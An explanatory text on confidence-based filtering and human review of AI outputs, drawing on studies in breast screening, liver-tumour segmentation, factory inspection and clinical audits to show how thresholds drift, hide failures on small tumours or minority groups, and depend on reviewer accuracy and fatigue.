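Filtering fails in three main ways. When new cases differ from those used to set the threshold, the model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, or the threshold can withhold far more or far fewer cases than planned. A filter can also raise accuracy by withholding the cases where users most need help. Average accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls. An organization can detect only some of these failures from the alert rate, so it also has to check a sample of the outputs it retains.

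### When new cases differ from old ones

Distribution shift can push all the confidence scores up or down but leave their order intact, in which case a new threshold fixes the filter. It can also disrupt the order, so that many errors get high scores, and then no threshold helps much.

Google's system for reading mammograms had the first problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 past screenings from the UK's National Health Service. They then ran it at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting its results affect anyone's care. The system gives each screening a cancer score and marks the woman for recall if the score is above a threshold. The threshold picks out suspicious mammograms rather than doubtful outputs, but it can drift just as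 an alert system's threshold can.

Kelly and colleagues set the first thresholds using historical data and reviewed them after about two weeks. The table shows the share of women that the system and the first human reader would have recalled.

| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

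The AI was meant to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the adjustment, it barely met that limit at the first service and still exceeded it by more than three points at the second.

The system ranked mammograms as well in the trial as in the historical data, with an AUROC for cancer of 0.98 in both, so the main problem was the threshold. The data used to set it were about eight years older than the trial, and clinics had bought new machines in the meantime. In the historical data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. The human readers' habits and the mix of patients had also changed. Kelly and colleagues expect that adjusting the threshold can correct moderate drift, but that large changes in imaging may require retraining.

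They had to adjust the threshold without knowing which of the system's decisions were right, because a missed cancer may take years to appear. They used the recall rate instead, which can show that a system recalls too many women but not how many cancers it misses.

*Trimming the Risk*, a 2024 factory study by Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, illustrates the second problem. They studied two networks that inspect printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles for defects. They calibrated the confidence scores with temperature scaling and chose thresholds on validation images, then applied the same thresholds to images from periods when the networks were performing badly in production. These rates follow from the percentages they published.

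| Images | Coverage | Error rate on all | Retained error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popsicle sticks, validation | 90.8% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Popsicle sticks, production | 82.3% | 23.7% | 20.2% |
| Bottles, validation | 95.7% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Bottles, production | 96.0% | 32.7% | 31.8% |

The bottle filter retained almost exactly the same share of images as before, but the error rate among them rose eightfold, so monitoring the alert rate alone would not have revealed the problem. On the popsicle sticks, a damaged ink dispenser had started to smudge the prints, a defect missing from the training images. Abbassi and colleagues deliberately collected images from bad periods, so their figures show how badly a filter can fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

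Abbassi and colleagues added a second filter that rejects images unlike the training data, using an autoencoder's compressed version of each image and a count of its pixel values. Together, the two filters lowered the error rate on the remaining images to about 15% for both products. The share of images kept fell to 59% for the popsicle sticks and 37% for the bottles, and the network had classified more than half of the rejected images correctly. The filters were meant to select images for retraining, where discarding correctly classified ones does little harm. In a factory, inspecting all the rejected products by hand would be expensive.

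Language classifiers can also lose most of the benefit of filtering. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* trained a model to label sentences as simple or complex in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. On sentences like those in training, withholding the 10% of labels it was least confident in raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. The paper then tested the model on encyclopedia articles, including some in new languages, and on Spanish news stories. The table shows the change in macro F1, in points out of 100, when the filter withheld 5% of sentences.

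| Test sentences | Highest probability | Average of 20 dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| English, like training | +1.86 | +1.82 |
| French, like training | +2.07 | +1.70 |
| English encyclopedias | +0.23 | +1.44 |
| French encyclopedias | +0.25 | +0.92 |
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.90 | +0.61 |
| Spanish news | −1.79 | +0.72 |

In English and French, a change in the type of text alone removed almost nine tenths of the gain from the simplest score. On the Spanish news, filtering by that score made the results worse, because only 15% of the sentences it withheld were wrong, about half the model's error rate on the whole test. The test had 334 sentences, so a 5% filter withheld only about 17, and the size of the loss is very uncertain.

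Averaging repeated passes with dropout took about 13 times as much computing time. It hardly helped on familiar sentences but kept much more of the gain from filtering on unfamiliar ones. Scores based on distance from the training data did surprisingly badly. Withholding 15% of sentences based on two of these scores lowered F1 on the English encyclopedias. This is probably because nearly every sentence in a new kind of text is unusual, so how unusual a sentence is doesn't help much in predicting whether the model misjudged it.

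### When the filter removes the cases that matter

A filter can work as designed and still not solve the hardest part of a task. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) found a clear example in software that outlines liver tumours on CT scans, described in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. They trained three kinds of network on data from 103 patients in one collection and tested them on 118 scans from a second collection and 15 from a third.

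The study measured the quality of the network's outlines with the Dice score. This is twice the volume shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 when they do not overlap. The best network, a convolutional one, averaged 0.685 on patients from the original collection and 0.366 on the 118 new scans. It missed the tumour completely in 29% of the new scans.

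Kutlu and colleagues ranked the scans by the network's average probability inside its own outline and sent the lowest-ranked ones to an expert. The network drew no outline for 22 scans, so they gave these a confidence of zero. They compared this filter with a perfect filter and with one that removed the empty outputs first and then chose any further scans at random.

| Coverage | Complete misses | Dice, confidence filter | Dice, empty outputs removed | Dice, perfect filter |
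|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.8% | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 90% | 20.8% | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 80% | 11.7% | 0.459 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| 70% | 7.2% | 0.516 | 0.450 | 0.521 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.627 | 0.450 | 0.664 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.686 | 0.449 | 0.728 |

Removing the empty outputs explains nearly all of the gain down to about 80% coverage. The 22 scans with empty outputs each score zero, so dropping them raises the average from 0.366 to 0.366 × 118/96 = 0.450 without any estimate of uncertainty. Below 80%, the confidence score adds information. At 70% coverage it comes very close to perfect filtering, and at 40% the retained scans reach the quality the network had on its original patients.

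The filter achieved this mostly by deferring small tumours. At 70% coverage, 66% of the 35 deferred scans had a total tumour volume under 5 mL, about the size of a ball two centimetres across, compared with 17% of the retained scans. The filter deferred about 62% of the patients with small tumours and 15% of the others. The average Dice score on the deferred scans was 0.01, so deferring them was right, but the network was almost no help in finding those tumours. A hospital that quoted only the 0.516 would mislead people about how well the software finds small tumours.

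Every scan in the test contained a tumour, so an empty output was always wrong. In ordinary use, many livers have no tumour, and an empty output is correct. A rule that gives every empty output zero confidence would send all those scans to a radiologist, but a hospital that dropped the rule would lose the part of the gain that came from it. The test therefore cannot show how much work the filter would save.

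The three networks tended to fail on the same scans, so combining them did not help. The average of all three had a Dice score of 0.358, slightly below the best single network's. Limiting the outlines to the liver raised the scores a little but did not reduce the number of complete misses. Kutlu and colleagues trace the failures mainly to tumour size. Patients with under 5 mL of tumour made up 1.9% of the training collection but 31.4% of the 118 new scans. Kutlu and colleagues recommend more varied training data and more attention to small tumours, and filtering cannot replace either.

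The transformer network, one of the other two, was also confident when it was wrong. It never gave an empty output, and when it missed a tumour completely, its highest probability in the scan averaged 0.977. In one case it outlined the spleen instead. Filtering to 50% coverage raised its Dice score only to 0.392, compared with 0.627 for the convolutional network.

The transformer's threshold also transferred badly. Kutlu and colleagues chose thresholds that kept 70% of the 15 scans in the third collection, then applied them to the 118 scans. The convolutional network kept 78.0%, the state-space network 83.1% and the transformer 40.7%. Chance may explain part of these differences, because 15 scans are too few to set a threshold precisely. Still, a hospital that had planned to review 30% of scans would have had to review 59% with the transformer.

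### When one group loses

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) that filtering can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that works for most cases but not for one group.

Suppose the company's model only has to separate spam from genuine messages. In its training data, nearly every message with a link was spam. The company then starts serving customers of a partner shop, who always paste in a link to their order. With invented figures, filtering might have this effect:

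| | Correct, all messages | Accuracy | Correct, retained | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other senders | 810 of 900 | 90% | 550 of 560 | 98% |
| Partner's customers | 40 of 100 | 40% | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Total | 850 of 1,000 | 85% | 560 of 590 | 95% |

The company sees accuracy rise by ten points, but accuracy for the partner's customers falls by seven. The filter also withholds 70% of their messages, compared with 38% of the others. Because of the link, the model labels most of their messages as spam with high confidence. It labels a message correctly only when the rest of the text outweighs the link, and its confidence is then lower. The filter therefore removes a larger share of the right answers (30 of 40) than of the wrong ones (40 of 60).

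Whether a group gains or loses often depends on how accurate the model was for that group to begin with. Give each answer a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, the odds that an answer with confidence c is right are

e^(2μc)

When μ is positive, the model is right more than half the time and its more confident answers are more reliable. A negative μ means that the model is usually wrong and its more confident answers are less reliable, so raising the threshold always lowers the group's accuracy. Real margins do not follow this curve exactly, but Jones and colleagues found growing gaps between groups on five image and text datasets. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, filtering helped all the groups. This requires knowing which groups matter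 before training.

Filtering can also work poorly for rare classes. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, most methods cut the rare class's share of the retained cases by more than half. Suppose 7% of borrowers default, and a model gives most of the future defaulters a 30% to 50% chance of defaulting. It predicts "will repay" for them with only 50% to 70% confidence, so the filter withholds these predictions first. The defaulters who remain are those the model rated as safe, so its most confident errors about defaulters stay in the retained cases.

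In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) measured the effect of filtering with AUC, here the chance that the model scores a random member of the rare class above a random member of the common one. They compared the standard rule, which withholds cases whose highest class probability is low, with a rule designed to raise AUC. The second rule estimates where the two classes overlap most in the ranking and withholds the cases there, even if their probabilities are far from 50%.

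| Dataset | Rare class | Standard rule, AUC at 99% and 75% target coverage | AUC rule, same coverages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMe (credit) | 6.7% | 0.861, 0.738 | 0.868, 0.904 |
| UCICredit | 22.1% | 0.772, 0.695 | 0.772, 0.809 |
| CSDS2 (credit) | 1.8% | 0.585, 0.536 | 0.616, 0.635 |
| Adult (income) | 24.6% | 0.928, 0.958 | 0.929, 0.963 |

Under the standard rule, withholding more cases made the retained predictions worse at separating the classes on the three credit datasets but better on Adult, so filtering does not always harm a rare class. The AUC rule gives lower overall accuracy on retained cases because it keeps more of the rare class. A bank looking for likely defaulters would usually accept the lower accuracy, but the standard rule would look better if only retained accuracy were reported.

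### Guarantees for each group

An organization can also require each group of questions to meet the error limit separately. Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject. Starting with the narrowest groups, their program looks for a threshold for each group that keeps the upper bound on its error rate below the limit. The program first checks a new question against the threshold of its narrowest group. If it found no such threshold for that group, or the question does not pass, it tries the next group up. The model abstains if the question passes no group's threshold. The program sets each broader group's threshold using only the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, since these tend to be harder.

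The program divides the 5% chance of failure among the groups, just as it does among thresholds when a developer tests several. With five groups and a 10% error limit, each group needs at least 44 retained labeled cases without an error, instead of the 29 it would need if the 5% were not divided. Small groups may therefore have no certified threshold of their own.

Salem and colleagues tested three language models on school science questions, with a 10% limit on the error rate among the answers kept after filtering. They split the questions at random 500 times and counted how often the error rate exceeded that limit.

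| Model | One threshold: coverage, error rate, over limit | Group thresholds: coverage, error rate, over limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9%, 7.0%, 11% of splits | 47.8%, 1.8%, 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5%, 6.7%, 9% | 47.5%, 2.0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4%, 5.4%, 9.4% | 8.4%, 2.5%, 3% |

Qwen answered 37 fewer questions per 100 and Llama 22 fewer. Dividing the chance of failure among the groups accounted for about 11 of Qwen's 37 fewer answers, and setting the broader thresholds on leftover questions accounted for most of the rest. When the mix of groups changed between calibration and testing, a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials.

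These results show the drawback of group guarantees more clearly than their benefit. The error rates are so far below 10% that the method must have withheld many answers it could safely have given. Salem and colleagues also used the model's own confidence to group questions by difficulty. With such groups, the method works much like a single stricter threshold, which would also have exceeded the limit less often. The test therefore does not show how well the method would protect, for example, people who write in a less common language.

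### Finding these failures during use

An organization can track the alert rate and the spread of confidence scores every day because neither requires labels. Tracking them would quickly have revealed the excess recalls in London and the transformer's low coverage on the new liver scans. But Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week, so a short run of unusual figures may mean little. Tracking how closely new inputs resemble the training data provides another warning, although models still answer many unfamiliar inputs correctly.

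An organization can find confident errors only by labeling some of the outputs its filter retains, because reviewers who check only the alerted cases never see them. A small random sample is enough to catch a large failure. If the bottle factory had checked 20 retained images and raised an alarm when at least four were wrong, the alarm would have had a less than 1% chance of going off at the expected error rate of 4%, and a 92% chance at the actual rate of 31.8%. Smaller changes require much larger samples. An organization would need to label about 400 retained outputs to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

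The company should sample randomly within each group that matters. The partner's customers sent only 5% of the retained messages in the example, so an overall sample of 100 would contain about five of theirs. A separate sample of 20 of their messages would contain about 13 errors, enough to make the problem obvious. The company should also compare how often the filter withholds each group's messages, which it can do without labels if it knows who sent each message.

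To find out whether the filter mainly removes the important cases, the organization also needs to label a sample of the alerted outputs. It can then compare the removed and retained outputs by class, severity or, for tumours, size. Comparing the real filter with a trivial one, such as one that removes only empty outputs, shows how much the confidence score contributes.

When the correct answer takes years to emerge or errors are rare, even these checks may be too slow. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for any group of women, but one ethnic group had only 21 cancers among 1,132 women, too few to draw a conclusion. They estimate that measuring the share of a group's cancers that the system finds, to within five percentage points, takes 150 to 200 cancers detected at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The London trial found 73 such cancers in 9,266 examinations.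 At that rate, each group would need about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations, so screening services would probably have to pool their data to check the smaller groups.

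## What happens when people review the flagged cases?

Human review makes a system more accurate only if reviewers are right about the flagged cases more often than the model is. Retained accuracy doesn't measure this because it excludes those cases. In breast screening, dividing the work between radiologists and AI has given good results, although the best-known alert there flags possible errors in the radiologist's reading, not the model's. In experiments, people judged a case differently when they knew a model had abstained on it, so their usual accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well they will review alerts.

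### The accuracy of the whole system

Suppose reviewers decide every alerted case. If the alert rate is w and the alert precision is p, the model was right on a share 1 − p of those cases. Using the reviewers' answers instead gives up w(1 − p) correct answers and gains wh, where h is the reviewers' accuracy on alerted cases. The change in system accuracy is

w(h − (1 − p))

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and alerts flag 100 cases, half of which the model got wrong. Of the 900 outputs that are not flagged, 850 are correct, so retained accuracy is 94.4%. System accuracy also depends on how many of the flagged cases the reviewers get right.

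| Reviewers' accuracy on alerted cases | Correct answers in total | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 | 95% |
| 80% | 930 | 93% |
| 50% | 900 | 90% |
| 40% | 890 | 89% |

Even perfect reviewers can't raise accuracy above 95%, because the other 50 errors are among the retained outputs, which they don't see. Reviewers who are right half the time leave accuracy at the model's own level. So do reviewers who approve every answer the model gave, since h then equals 1 − p.

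The formula can also separate the good that reviewers do from the harm. If they correct a share c of the errors they see and spoil a share d of the correct answers, the change is

w(pc − (1 − p)d)

When most alerts are false alarms, even a small d can lower accuracy. The improved message-sorting model from the earlier example gets 1% of messages wrong. Its filter sends about 152 of every 1,000 messages to review, and only about 7 of those are wrong. Reviewers who correct 80% of the errors but wrongly change 5% of the correct answers would fix about five messages and spoil about seven, so accuracy would fall from 99.0% to 98.8%.

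An organization can check whether this is happening by recording what each review changed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes counting four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case on. The proposal is theoretical and includes no data, but the first three counts are the inputs to the formula.

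### Letting the AI decide only the clear cases

Many organizations already have people judging every case, so they need to know whether adding a model improves on the accuracy of people alone. If reviewers are equally accurate on the deferred cases with or without the model, adding it changes overall accuracy by (1 − w)(a − g), where a is the model's accuracy on the retained cases and g is the people's accuracy on the same cases. A model that is less accurate than people overall can therefore still improve the system if it is more accurate than they are on the retained cases.

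*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on past mammograms from the German screening program. The model scores how suspicious each examination looks. The system clears examinations below a lower threshold as normal and marks those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides everything in between.

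The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The last three rows use different pairs of thresholds.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
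| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | |
| Both, highest specificity | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist. With the main setting, which Leibig and colleagues had chosen on separate data, combining the two raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point over the radiologist alone. Out of 1,000 cancers, the radiologist would find 872, the AI 846, and the two together 898. The other settings improved one measure but lowered the other.

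Leibig and colleagues simulated these results, using radiologists' recorded decisions for the uncertain examinations and assuming that radiologists would accept every confident decision by the AI. They counted only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation doesn't measure how the system handles cancers that both of the usual two readers missed. The comparison is with a single reader, and the second reader had already caught some of the "extra" cancers. Vara, the company developing the system, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

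### An alert on the radiologist's reading

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, followed a later version of this system in everyday use (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every examination, and if either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software.

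The software labeled clearly unsuspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it had a feature Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the examination without seeing the AI's assessment. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area, and prompted the radiologist to look again.

Unlike other alerts in the literature, this one appears when the model is confident and warns that the *radiologist* may be wrong. Showing the alert only after the first reading also gives the radiologist less opportunity to defer to the model.

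| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

In the 1,726 cases where no alert appeared, the radiologists using the software had already found the examination suspicious. About one in eleven displayed alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. That precision is low compared with most filters, but fewer than seven in 1,000 women were diagnosed with cancer overall. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan two to three years of follow-up to find out.

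After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The 204 cancers found after an accepted alert amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the difference in cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues may overstate the benefit when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, because in some cases the other radiologist might have raised the suspicion anyway.

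The study was observational, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the examinations labeled "normal", then switched to other software with better viewing tools for the rest. This left a larger share of likely cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so about half of the reported difference comes from correcting for the radiologists' choices. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis to make this correction. Several alternative methods supported the result, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as expected. A randomized trial would still be stronger evidence. Two of the authors worked for Vara.

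It is also unclear how much the additional diagnoses helped the women. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could be due to chance. However, 142 of the 204 cancers found after an alert were invasive.

The "normal" label may have influenced radiologists more than the alert did, because they could see it before they looked at the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. Surely part of that difference arose because the labeled examinations were easier. Radiologists still sent 8,032 "normal" examinations to a conference and found 20 cancers among them, so they did not follow the label blindly.

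Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labeled "normal". Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes a different prospective study that tried such a workflow. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The two workflows differ, so this result doesn't refute the calculation, but it is a reason not to count on fewer recalls.

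### What should reviewers see?

A reviewer who knows the model's answer may follow it, and alerts mark the cases where that answer is most likely to be wrong. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 paid participants whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and its answers were right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper.

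| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | about 56.4% |
| Participant told that the model deferred | 61.9% correct | about 58.9% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it would have answered. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people expect a hard photograph and look more carefully, though they did not measure how long people took.

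Showing participants the model's answer alone raised their accuracy by about 5 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 9 when it was wrong. People and the model tended to find the same photographs hard. Most participants already agreed with the model when it was right, so seeing its answer changed few minds. On the photographs it got wrong, they were closer to guessing and easier to mislead.

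These shared difficulties also make it risky to estimate h from people's ordinary work. Individual volunteers had labeled about 96% of the project's photographs correctly, while the paid participants, when shown no message, labeled 58.4% of the deferred ones correctly. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two groups were different people, but much of the drop must be due to the deferred photographs being harder.

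A message that helps in one task can do harm in another. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which require different treatments. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the model's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

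The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or among the few correct ones withheld.

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Model's prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns are shares of the conditions that patients did not have and did have, respectively. Withholding bad predictions was better than showing them, and it eliminated the excess unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed more needed treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn attention away from the withheld one. In the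 Serengeti study, people answered only one question about each photograph, so neither problem could arise.

A simulation based on the clinicians' unaided decisions would have set h at 62%, but the measured figure was 55%. The difference was not statistically significant, and because the unaided cases always came first, tiredness or waning interest could explain part of it. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used AI decision tools at work, compared with 13 among the others. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

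### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the model is unsure, whether or not the person would do better. Suppose the message-sorting model is 70% sure of two messages. One is a billing complaint, which reviewers sort correctly 95% of the time, and the other is an obscure error report, which they sort correctly 55% of the time. The threshold treats both messages the same, even though sending the complaint to a reviewer raises its chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points and sending the error report lowers its chance by 15.

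"Learning to defer" methods account for the reviewers' strengths. According to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), early versions estimated the confidence of both the model and the expert, and deferred to the expert when the expert's was higher. Later versions train the model to complement the expert by focusing its training on cases the expert finds hard.

Bondi and colleagues selected their photographs with a simple rule of this kind, which defers a photograph whenever the model's score falls between two limits. A program tries many pairs of limits on labeled photographs. Among the pairs that defer no more than a set share, it keeps the one that gives the model and people the highest combined accuracy. The chosen rule deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. The model was right on 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest.

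The program used volunteers' past labels to estimate how well reviewers would do. Participants would label about 60% of those 1,297 photographs correctly at the accuracy rates measured in the experiment when the model's answer was hidden. That is roughly 25 more correct answers than the model would give alone. Skilled volunteers would probably do better, but how well a deferral rule works depends on how accurately it estimates the skill of the people who will receive the cases.

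CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* lists the data this kind of system needs: the model's predictions on a set of images, clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and the true diagnoses. On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind describes these settings as hypothetical, so the result assumes that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would any other, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

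Better deferral can also save reviewers' time. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added the model's uncertainty to an earlier deferral method. In detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays, this change cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% while the F1 score stayed at 0.96. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that needed a radiologist for only 8% to 26% of patients. Radiologists were better at recognizing advanced scarring and the model was better at early stages, and dividing the work helps most when strengths differ in this way.

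### How much review does a target require?

The less accurate the reviewers are, the more cases they have to review to reach the same system accuracy. Suppose an agent is right on 75% of cases, its alerts are no better than random, and the system needs to reach 80%. Each case reviewed at 90% accuracy adds 0.15 correct answers on average, so reviewers must review a third of the cases. At 80% accuracy, each review adds only 0.05, so they must review all of them.

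*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 AI agents doing clinical audits. Each agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then states its confidence. Low-confidence answers go to a clinician. The study used 375 cases to set a confidence threshold for each agent and another 375 to test whether the agent and reviewers together met the target.

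Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. Reaching a target of 76% required reviewing 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, mainly because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers better. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them met the requirement, so all its cases needed review.

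Those figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation with other assumptions, for all 16 agents and 31 targets.

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Average share of cases reviewed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 76.3% |

Lowering the assumption from 90% to 80% added 23 percentage points to the review burden. At 80%, every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target. The size of the effect depends partly on the method, since some targets were above 80% and each threshold had to beat its target by five points on the first set of cases.

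No clinicians reviewed any cases in this study. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case, although a stricter threshold changes which cases they see. It would be more useful for a company to know the lowest reviewer accuracy at which its chosen threshold still meets the target. At the 76% target, this minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so the plan for Sonnet 5 would still work with much less accurate reviewers.

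### Tired reviewers and full queues

Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a working day. Alert fatigue occurs when people stop taking alerts seriously after many false alarms. A rejected alert does not prove fatigue, and the German radiologists may have been right to reject about half of theirs. But a reviewer who has just seen twenty correct answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. If alert precision is 5%, a reviewer who approves every flagged answer will be right 95% of the time and will appear to be doing good work by most measures.

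*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they settle into a task and then decline as their workload builds up. Each deferral uses some of the reviewer's capacity, so the system has to account for how sending one case affects later ones. Its test environment simulates human performance using curves based on psychological research. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks changes in experts' reliability over time. On ordinary images, chest X-rays and hate speech, its method made teams of people and AI more accurate than standard learning to defer did. Most of the gain remained when the system received feedback on whether the expert was right for deferred cases only, and after a delay.

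The message-sorting company can apply the same idea without a new algorithm. Its original model was right on 66% of the 200 alerted messages, so once a tired reviewer's accuracy drops below that, using the model's answers for the rest of the queue would get more messages right. Saving those messages for the next morning would be better still.

Reviewers' time limits the alert rate, whatever the ideal threshold. If 1,000 messages produce 200 alerts, and each takes two minutes to review, one person needs six hours and 40 minutes. If the alert rate rises from 20% to 30%, as it can when a threshold drifts as it did in the NHS breast-screening trial, the same messages take ten hours. Content moderators face similar limits. Estimates based on average handling times can also be too low, because alerted cases tend to take longer. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on an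 examination with a safety-net alert, more than three times as long as on one with neither an alert nor a "normal" label. Bondi and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated that their rule would reduce the time people spend on photographs from 302 hours a month to at most three.

To measure h directly, a company can mix cases with known answers into the review queue, with the same share of wrong model outputs as real alerts. If reviewers are right about 80% of the time, the company needs roughly 250 such cases to estimate their accuracy to within five percentage points. It should spread these cases over the whole shift, because testing only fresh reviewers would miss the hours when they are most likely to approve whatever the model wrote.

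## How do alerts about harmful content differ from alerts about likely errors?

An alert about harmful content warns about the damage an output could do, even if every word is correct. The alert is a prediction by a classifier or language model, so there will be false alarms and misses. Harmful content is usually rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is fairly good. A miss can also do far more harm than a false alarm, so companies set some of these alerts to go off on requests that are probably harmless.

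### A second alert for unsure predictions

Suppose the message-sorting company also screens messages for threats against its staff. A classifier estimates the probability that each message is a threat and flags those above 50%. Predictions close to 50% could easily be wrong, so the company can add a second alert that sends those messages to a person. This second alert is about likely errors, and the company can judge it by coverage and retained accuracy.

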